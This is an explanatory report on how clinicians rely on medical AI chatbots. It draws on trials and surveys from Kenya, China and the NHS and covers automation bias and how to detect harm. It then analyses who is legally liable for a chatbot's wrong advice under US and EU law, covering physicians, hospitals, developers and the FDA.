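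### A short checking procedure

Bihorac describes one of the errors planted in the first trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. A blood test shows antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The chatbot suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. To support this, it cites the result of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but the case includes no such test.

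The procedure below combines some ordinary precautions with the tested safeguards that a clinician working alone can use. No trial has tested it as a whole.

| Step | In this case | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down your answer and the main findings, or write that you don't know. | "Myasthenia gravis: drooping eyelids, worse later in the day, antibodies." | Experiments with mixed results: less deference in Xu's, no gain in accuracy with heart sounds |
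| 2. Give the model the findings but not your answer. | List the symptoms and the blood result, and ask what could explain them. | Simulations by Lopez and colleagues and a small analysis by Everett and colleagues; no trial of the effect on doctors' decisions |
| 3. Compare every fact about the patient with the record. | There is no electromyogram. | Judgement |
| 4. Open a source for the claim that would do most harm if it were wrong, and check that it applies to this patient. | A neurology reference says that ALS seldom causes drooping eyelids. | Judgement; the CORA study shows that a source can seem to support a wrong answer |
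| 5. List what a safe plan must include, then look for what is missing. | Test her breathing, because the disease can weaken those muscles too. | Judgement, based on how many severe errors are omissions |
| 6. If you and the model still disagree, ask someone who has seen neither answer. | Give a neurologist only the findings. | Judgement |

Even a doctor who knew little about either disease would find this error in under a minute using the third step. The step would miss other errors. If the chatbot had correctly named myasthenia gravis but recommended ciprofloxacin for a urinary infection, every fact about the patient might match the record. The doctor would need a drug reference to learn that ciprofloxacin can worsen the muscle weakness.

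A second reading may also help. In a study of AI answers about cardiac surgery, Leon reports that reviewers' most common error was accepting flawed output on first review. On the five most important measures, 10.16% of the second-round ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable.

The sixth step matters because a doctor who never changes an answer when the tool disagrees gains nothing from using it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who reconsidered after seeing the model's analysis improved their answers far more often than they made them worse.

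If the whole procedure takes five minutes, a doctor who asks 20 questions a day would spend 100 minutes on it, which few doctors have. A reasonable compromise, also based on judgement, is for doctors to leave their own answer out of every question, check the patient's details every time, and use the remaining steps only when the model's answer would change a prescription, a test or a decision to send someone home.

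## Surveys of clinicians and studies of tools in daily use

Clinicians follow some of a language model's bad advice in real consultations. In the most detailed study, from clinics in Kenya, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the patient's final record. A later version of the same tool reduced clinicians' errors overall, but neither of the two large studies of that version found a clear effect on patients' health. Surveys show that many clinicians use these tools, but provide little information about how often they check the answers.

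### Surveys

OpenEvidence seems to be the AI tool that US physicians use most. Ram Paragi's 2026 assessment of OpenEvidence, written for doctors and trainees in Louisiana, collects the figures on its use. The company says more than 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence daily, but has not published how it defines or measures daily use. In a 2026 survey of hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) at one large urban teaching hospital, 66.7% used AI in their clinical work and 51.9% used OpenEvidence. Years in practice made no significant difference. A 2025 survey of more than 1,000 physicians found 71 AI tools in use, with OpenEvidence accounting for 44.9% of the reported use.

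Physicians may use OpenEvidence mostly to confirm what they already think. Paragi describes a study in which four physicians looked back at cases and rated the tool's answers out of 4. The answers scored 3.75 for relevance but 1.95 for their effect on the decision. A tool used this way will seldom lead a doctor to abandon a correct plan, but it can still do harm by confirming a mistaken one, with no visible change in the doctor's behaviour.

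None of these figures shows how often clinicians check an answer. Asking clinicians would give only a rough idea, because people tend to overestimate how careful they are. The software could record whether a clinician opened a linked source, but not whether they read it.

Kim and colleagues surveyed health professionals and researchers in several countries, asking directly about errors, and received 70 complete responses. They report that 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so the number who answered probably varied between questions.

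The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Seventy people can't represent the clinicians of several countries, and those who have been misled by a chatbot have more reason than most to answer a survey about hallucinations. Some respondents may have met the errors in research, where an invented reference does not reach a patient. Kim and colleagues also define hallucination so broadly that a single bad sentence in a year of daily use could justify a "yes". But the true figure could also be higher, because respondents could report only the errors they had noticed.

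### AI Consult in Kenya

Most patients at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, see a clinical officer. Clinical officers train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a tool called AI Consult into its patient records. In the first version, from early 2024, the clinician pressed a button to ask for advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

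*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the second version of AI Consult, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

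Judging from the published figures, the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so the tool had more room to help than it would in a setting where errors are rare. When two raters assessed the same visit, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error only modestly more often than expected by chance. The raters saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees took part.

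At first, clinicians largely ignored the warnings. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red light still showing, even though the control group couldn't see the lights. Penda's managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red light fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the control group. The reduction in errors was also larger after the coaching.

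This way of encouraging use has a risk, because a clinician who correctly overrules a mistaken red warning gets a worse score than one who gives in to it. Penda had reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good, so the pressure probably helped more than it hurt. But at a hospital with a less accurate tool, the same scoring could train staff to over-rely on it.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. In three of the reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a drug that should not be given in early pregnancy.

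A randomised trial followed in 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics.

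The trial makes a large harm unlikely, since the estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But the researchers designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Expert reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI group. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. Since they considered more than 90% of the warnings sound, in most of those cases the clinician must have relied on the advice too little.

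### What clinicians did when AI Consult was wrong

The figures on harmful advice come from the first version of the tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Each contained the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes, a far fuller record than most hospitals keep.

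The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 records. Many were easy to spot, as when the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. Harmful recommendations appeared in 115 records (7.8%), most often as an unsuitable drug or a missed diagnosis. The reviewers rated 37 of them as major concerns. Clinicians seemed to adopt the harmful advice fully or partly in 58% of the 115 cases (25 fully and 42 partly).

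Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The clinicians' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 records, and helpful advice led them to fully or partly remove the risk in only 118 (22%).

The gap between 58% and 22% may mostly reflect a reluctance to edit rather than any special faith in bad advice. When the researchers later re-examined the 37 major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice required a change of plan. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all the records.

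To estimate relative self-reliance in real care, reviewers would need to separate cases in which harmful advice contradicted a safe plan from those in which it endorsed an unsafe one. They could then base the estimate on the first group. The second group also matters, because a tool that approves a mistake removes a chance to catch it. In Korom and colleagues' study, raters found a treatment error in about a third of the visits in which the final light for treatment was green.

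Follow-up reviews found that none of the 115 recommendations had harmed a patient. But if 67 patients received care that reflected harmful advice and none was injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### A chatbot that interviewed patients before the doctor did

A trial in China tested more directly whether doctors copy a model's assessments. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two busy hospitals. Two-thirds first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before seeing the patient. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes without it.

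To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained software to guess from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used PreA. Wholesale copying should have made those notes differ from the notes of doctors who had no report. The software scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what a coin toss would achieve with this mix of notes. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

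The trial was designed to prevent doctors from pasting the chatbot's text into the hospital's record, since they saw the report only on the patient's phone. Its result is good evidence that they did not paste the text, but a tool built into the record would make copying much easier.

The test could also have missed less obvious reliance. If the chatbot suggested acid reflux for a patient with angina and the doctor accepted it, the note would look like any other note about reflux. If this happened to three patients in 100, the notes as a whole would hardly change, so the software would have nothing to detect. The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group, but those counts don't distinguish wrong diagnoses from right ones. The sample was fairly small, at 876 notes, and doctors had left the relevant part of the note blank in roughly a quarter to a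 third of the assisted cases.

Other results suggest that the reports did influence doctors. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses. When both the report and the doctor's note gave a diagnosis, the diagnoses matched more than 90% of the time. They may have matched because the chatbot was right or because the doctors followed it.

The trial could have distinguished these explanations if the control patients had also used PreA and the researchers had hidden the reports from their doctors. If the doctors' diagnoses had matched the hidden reports as often as they matched the visible ones, that would have suggested that the visible reports had little influence.

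### Medication reviews on NHS records

In a medication review, a professional checks whether a patient's drugs are still safe and suitable. The NHS has too few staff to carry out all the reviews it aims for. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do them. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician then judged its output.

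The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including what to do, for only 46.9% of patients. Of the 178 failures, 14% were factual errors, such as the claim that the heart drug Monomil XL contained an opioid. In most of the others, the model failed to take account of the patient or of how care works in practice. For example, a woman was taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets together because no single tablet gives 3.75 mg. The model took this for a duplicate and advised stopping one. It also recommended restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier.

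A second review of each failure suggested that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. One could have caused severe harm. The study used past records and no clinician acted on the output, so it can't show how many of these errors a busy pharmacist would have caught.

It does contain an unexpected measurement of reliance, though, because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on the same patients, it often flagged people it had previously passed as safe. From this inconsistency, they calculated that a reviewer unaffected by the model's output should have agreed with it at most about 87.8% of the time. The clinician agreed 95.7% of the time. Normand and colleagues attribute the difference of about 8 points to anchoring.

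This is a rough estimate based on one reviewer. But that reviewer was an expert whose whole task was to find the model's mistakes, so a busy clinician might well be swayed more. The perfect score for finding patients with problems may also be too high, because the reviewer may have missed the same problems the model did.

### Why harm is hard to see

In a clinic, often nobody knows the right answer, as researchers do when they plant an error in a trial. Normand and colleagues first hoped to use past medication reviews as the standard, but the records didn't help because doctors changed patients' drugs within three months about as often after reviews that had found a problem (30.8%) as after those that had found none (30.2%). Patients' own reports can also mislead. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only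 appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted a prescription.

Use of the tools also often goes unrecorded. At the VA, nobody could tell which notes a chatbot had drafted. Clinicians notice benefits more easily than harms. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a murmur in a baby's heart during a visit in which AI Consult was checking her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. If she had instead seen a green light and concluded that no further examination was needed, she would have had no reason to remember the visit.

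Finally, an average mixes the patients a tool helps with those it harms. In the made-up example below, two groups of clinicians each see 10,000 patients. The software generates advice for every visit but hides it from one group. Penda's software already has a setting for this, called shadow mode.

| Visits | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gave harmful advice | 200 | 200 |
| Clinician made the error that the advice recommended | 60 | 110 |
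| Clinician made any other error | 2,940 | 2,490 |
| All visits with an error | 3,000 | 2,600 |

Errors fall by 13%, so a study that reported only the total would correctly describe the tool as a success but miss the 50 patients for whom the advice caused an error. A review of only the clinicians who saw the advice would instead attribute all 110 errors to the tool, although about 60 of them would have happened anyway.

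To produce a table like this, a clinic would have to save the clinician's plan before the advice appears, the exact advice, and the final prescription or referral. Reviewers would then judge a random sample of visits before seeing the tool's advice, so that it couldn't anchor them. The sample would need to be large, because if 2% of visits involved harmful advice, 1,000 reviews would find only about 20 cases. Reviewing only the visits in which the clinician's plan differed from the advice would take less work, but would miss every mistake that appeared in both.

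A 14-day follow-up can catch an untreated infection but will usually miss an overlooked cancer. Linking the saved advice to hospital letters, test results and diagnoses over the next year would reveal more of the errors that take longer to appear, and would show which of the reviewers' judgements were wrong.

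## Who is liable under current law

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent to rely on a language model. Lawyers therefore must reason from older rules on medical negligence and defective products. Under those rules, a physician who prescribes a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot would probably be liable for the injury, and the hospital often would be too. The developer's liability in the United States is much less certain. In the EU, a new law will make it easier to sue software companies over products they put on the market after 9 December 2026.

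In the hypothetical case from the first section, the doctor relies on a chatbot's answer without checking it and prescribes the full dose of a blood thinner to a patient with failing kidneys. Suppose the patient then bleeds into the brain and is left disabled. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, and would have to prove something different against each.

### The physician

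To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. Nobody would dispute the duty, but whether the doctor breached it depends on the standard of care. A reasonably competent doctor would almost certainly have checked the dose, because kidney failure is a well-known reason to reduce the dose of many drugs and the check takes three minutes. The doctor also can't claim to have overlooked the kidney failure, because the chat log records the doctor entering it.

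English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. Few doctors would currently defend prescribing a blood thinner based only on a chatbot's answer when a drug reference was available.

Causation may be harder to prove, because people also bleed on the correct dose. In most US states and in England, the patient has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If $R_1$ is the risk of a bleed at the wrong dose and $R_0$ the risk at the right one, the chance that the error caused a given bleed is roughly

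$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_1}$$

With made-up risks of 5% and 2%, the formula gives 60%, which is enough. With 5% and 3%, it gives 40%, and the patient could lose even though the doctor was careless. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically. A blood test showing far too much of the drug in the patient's body would strengthen the claim.

Legal writers mostly reject the defence that the chatbot gave the dose when the tool advises a human. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023), a literature review, reports a proposal that developers should be liable for autonomous systems that are used properly, while clinicians remain liable when they can evaluate the output themselves. The doctor could easily have evaluated the dose. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) likens negligently using a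 flawed recommendation to misreading a diagnostic test. In an article in The Hospitalist from around 2023, the defence lawyer Kenneth Rashbaum said a patient would have a very strong argument if the clinician had relied on the software instead of records, test results and examination findings.

Reliance on a chatbot could still help a doctor who had acted reasonably. There might be no breach if the doctor had checked the dose in a reference that contained the same mistake, or if no competent colleague would have spotted the error. The doctor would then win because they had taken enough care, and the chatbot's answer would be only part of the evidence of that care.

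Price and colleagues set out the possible combinations in *JAMA* in 2019. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* summarises the two risky ones, and the other two follow from the standard of care.

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Legal risk if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Low |
| Standard care | Rejects it for something else | High |
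| Nonstandard care | Follows it | High |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Low |

In every row, the risk depends on the care the patient received, regardless of where the idea came from. The blood thinner case belongs in the third row, but the doctor would have thought it belonged in the first, because the full dose is standard for most people.

The standard of care can change. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) cite legal scholars who argue that doctors may eventually be negligent if they fail to consult a good AI tool. Etkin and Joralemon also suggest that doctors may soon have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. Neither duty is established. According to Medical Economics, 18 US and European surgeons in focus groups did not consider AI part of the current standard of care,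 though many expected it to become part of it. They generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs.

Rashbaum, Etkin and Joralemon all advise doctors to record how they used a tool and why they accepted or rejected its advice. A note that the doctor compared a chatbot's dose with the drug reference would help the doctor in court, but a note only that the dose came from a chatbot would probably help the patient's lawyer.

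### Medical boards and regulators

A regulator can restrict or remove a doctor's licence whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license physicians, adopted guidance on AI in 2024. Under that guidance, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm that follows. A physician who acts on an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and saying that the software recommended it is unlikely to be enough. The guidance does not bind the state boards, which make their own disciplinary decisions.

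The UK's General Medical Council takes much the same position in its ordinary standards. Its prescribing guidance makes doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign, with no exception for advice from software. A single wrong dose would not usually end a doctor's career in either country, but a doctor who kept prescribing from a chatbot without checking, or who hid it after a patient was hurt, would be in much more serious trouble.

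### The hospital

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if a hospital employs the doctor, the patient can usually claim against the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong. But many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, in which case the patient may need to show that the hospital itself was negligent.

Courts in many US states accept such claims. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four duties that a hospital owes its patients: to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, to select competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. The first and last duties fit chatbots well. If the hospital had bought the chatbot, a lawyer could ask whether anyone tested it on patients with kidney failure, what staff were told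 about its errors, and who was monitoring it.

If the doctor used a personal account, the hospital would argue that it never supplied the tool. That argument is weaker if managers knew staff were using chatbots and set no rules. In a case against any hospital, a patient's lawyer would want evidence like the VA inspectors' finding that nobody was monitoring the clinical use of general chat tools. A hospital that instructs its doctors to use a tool makes their reliance look more reasonable and takes on more of the risk.

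Health care providers are liable in most US states when a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Anderson also described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act on their own. Stanford HAI's *Who's fault when AI fails health care* points out that tools with a person in the loop may create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a lawyer can connect the error to how the person used the tool.

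Contracts can shift more of the cost to the hospital. Sue Boisvert, a patient safety manager at a malpractice insurer, told The Hospitalist that vendors have probably protected themselves with indemnity terms in the purchase agreement. Depending on the wording, a hospital that sues the vendor for a share of the damages may already have agreed to cover the vendor's losses.

### The developer

In the US, a patient can sue the maker of a defective product without a contract and, for some kinds of defect, without proving carelessness. A language model's developer would first argue that a wrong answer is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia and then picking and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, but suggested that software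 might be treated differently if it fails to yield the result it was designed for.

A federal district court came closer to the question in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon report that the court held that a chatbot can be a product for claims about defective design, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The judge limited this to defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. If a medical chatbot ignored a patient's kidney failure when suggesting a dose and the patient had a brain bleed, the patient would argue that the chatbot was badly designed, and the developer would argue that the dose was an idea expressed in the app and therefore outside the ruling.

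Even if the chatbot counts as a product, the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient. Under this rule, which courts developed for drugs and devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by giving adequate warnings to the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can pass on what matters. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the rule may still protect a developer whose AI advises a clinician. If a chatbot advises patients directly, the rule does not protect the developer because there is no intermediary. In the blood thinner case, the chatbot advised a doctor, so the rule could protect the developer from the claim.

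There are good reasons to doubt that the rule transfers well to language models. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) gives two reasons for the rule, which are that doctors were better placed than patients to interpret a warning and that manufacturers had no practical way to warn patients directly. But when a language model invents a convincing chain of evidence, the doctor may be less able than the developer to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation* (2026) adds that the analogy is strained when a clinician can't realistically verify the output. This objection is strong for a summary of a 500-page record but fairly weak for a dose the doctor could have looked up in three minutes.

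A better argument for the patient is that the warning was inadequate. Drug labels warn about particular dangers, such as kidney failure. A line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes does not identify which answers are wrong, and doctors see it so often that they probably stop reading it. The doctrine also applies only to failure-to-warn claims, so it would not by itself defeat a design defect claim.

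Developers also rely on their terms of use. OpenAI's help page for its clinicians' version leaves every care decision to the clinician. Its general consumer terms have told users to check output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, and have capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous year. The patient never agreed to these terms, so the terms generally can't take away the patient's claim. They matter more if the doctor pays damages and then tries to recover some of the money from the developer. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), a physician argues that a disclaimer can even count against the doctor, who has agreed in writing that the judgement was theirs alone.

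### The Alabama heart-screening case

The closest thing to a precedent is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for a heart check in August 2015, after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols.

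Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements came back normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited disease of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before he died.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge dismissed the whole case before trial. The Supreme Court upheld part of that decision and reversed the rest.

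| Claim | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | No evidence that it had failed in any task that was its own |
| Fraud by HeartWise, through its website | Revived | Evidence that the website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic, through its waiting-room displays | Dismissal upheld | Sampson had already come for his appointment |

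The court had several reasons for not holding the developer, HeartWise, liable. One was its licence, which gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives this as the reason for the outcome. Another was that Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of misinterpreting the tests and failing to diagnose the disease, which were the doctors' tasks. She had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly, used inaccurate protocols or designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiology expert also said that the programme suited people in their 50s, and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old.

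The court accepted that a material mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. It treated HeartWise as responsible for the accuracy of the protocols, but found no evidence that they were inaccurate. So the decision does not establish that a licence clause always protects a software company.

The revived fraud claim may be the more important part of the decision for AI companies. The claim against HeartWise rested on website advertising similar to its brochure, which promised that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The majority thought a reasonable person could conclude that the website had influenced Sampson. One justice disagreed, partly because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister. The court allowed the claim to continue without deciding whether the advertising was false.

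*Sampson* is only an analogy for the blood thinner case. HeartWise's software applied fixed rules to measurements and did not write advice. Nobody proved that its report was wrong, whereas the chatbot gave a wrong dose. The court did not decide whether the doctors were negligent to rely on the report, which is the question a chatbot case would raise. It also applied Alabama law, which other states need not follow.

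The slow pace of the Sampson case also helps explain why there is no ruling on language models yet. Sampson died in October 2015, and more than seven years later the case was going back to the trial court. At that pace, a patient harmed in 2024 by a chatbot's advice to a doctor would not get an appeal ruling until after 2030, and many malpractice cases settle before any ruling. The lawsuits now in the news come from people who used chatbots themselves. In July 2026, for example, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

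### The Texas settlement over accuracy claims

Public authorities can act against misleading claims before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

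In the settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised accuracy figures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The settlement was based on the state's consumer protection law. It did not involve an injured patient, and no court decided whether the figures were false.

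A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers find no severe errors in $n$ summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, a company would need reviewers to check about 300,000 summaries carefully and find no severe errors. A hospital that sees such a figure should ask how many summaries the reviewers checked and what they counted as severe.

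If the doctor or hospital in the blood thinner case had chosen the chatbot because of a false statement about its accuracy, they might have their own claim against the developer. The doctor would still have had a duty to check the dose.

### When the FDA treats a tool as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it applies this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. This guidance is not binding, but its four conditions come from the statute, and software must meet all four to be excluded. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to a hypothetical tool that recommends blood thinner doses to doctors.

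| Condition | The dosing tool |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing | Meets it, if the tool uses only facts such as age, weight and a kidney test result |
| It works with medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels | Meets it, if the sources are well accepted |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | A single specific dose fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules where only one option is clinically appropriate |
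| It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently | Depends on what the doctor can see |

The last condition matters most for language models. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, the data they used, and what is known or missing about the patient. A tool that displayed the kidney result beside the relevant passage of the drug label would have a good chance of meeting the condition, while one that gave the usual dose without a source would probably fail. At a public briefing in March on the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software based on a language model may meet the condition if it "can sufficiently enable" this review.

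The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The agency also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when someone must act quickly. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours therefore remains a device, though officials said this does not apply to every 24-hour prediction. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for not defining which decisions are time-critical.

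The last condition concerns only what the software lets doctors do, but they may not do it. Physicians in the CORA study could see the cited passages and still changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review a recommendation in practice, but it has not specified what the test should involve.

These conditions might not apply to the general chatbot in the blood thinner case. Whether software is a device depends mainly on its maker's intended use, so a doctor's clinical question doesn't make a general-purpose product a device. Software meant to give patients medical recommendations is a device, because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals.

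Device status also affects lawsuits, sometimes in the maker's favour. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, called premarket approval. The maker of a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed can't use that defence.

The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is a consultation and creates no new duties. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses to it.

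### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. A company can't use its terms of use to exclude this liability.

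These rules would help the patient in the blood thinner case, who could not reasonably be expected to explain why a language model's answer did not account for the kidneys. But the difficulty with books also arises in EU law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because its advice was wrong.

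The preamble to the new directive also says that information is not a product. A developer could therefore argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient would reply that the software's function is to produce the answer, so a dangerously wrong answer shows that the software is defective. The patient probably has the better argument, but no court has decided the point. *Beyond Automation* notes that the directive's practical effect will also depend on how each country implements it.

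The directive leaves the rules on doctors' negligence to national law. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that physicians may choose their methods but must meet the standard of their specialty, and that no such standard yet exists for using AI. Physicians are not automatically liable for a device's technical errors. A doctor can check a dose without knowing how the software produced it, although the article argues that opaque systems make errors nearly impossible to recognise.

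The AI Act, a separate EU law, sets safety duties for AI but does not itself compensate patients. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of such a device. This includes much diagnostic and treatment software. Systems that triage emergency patients are also high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and hospitals must assign that oversight to competent staff.

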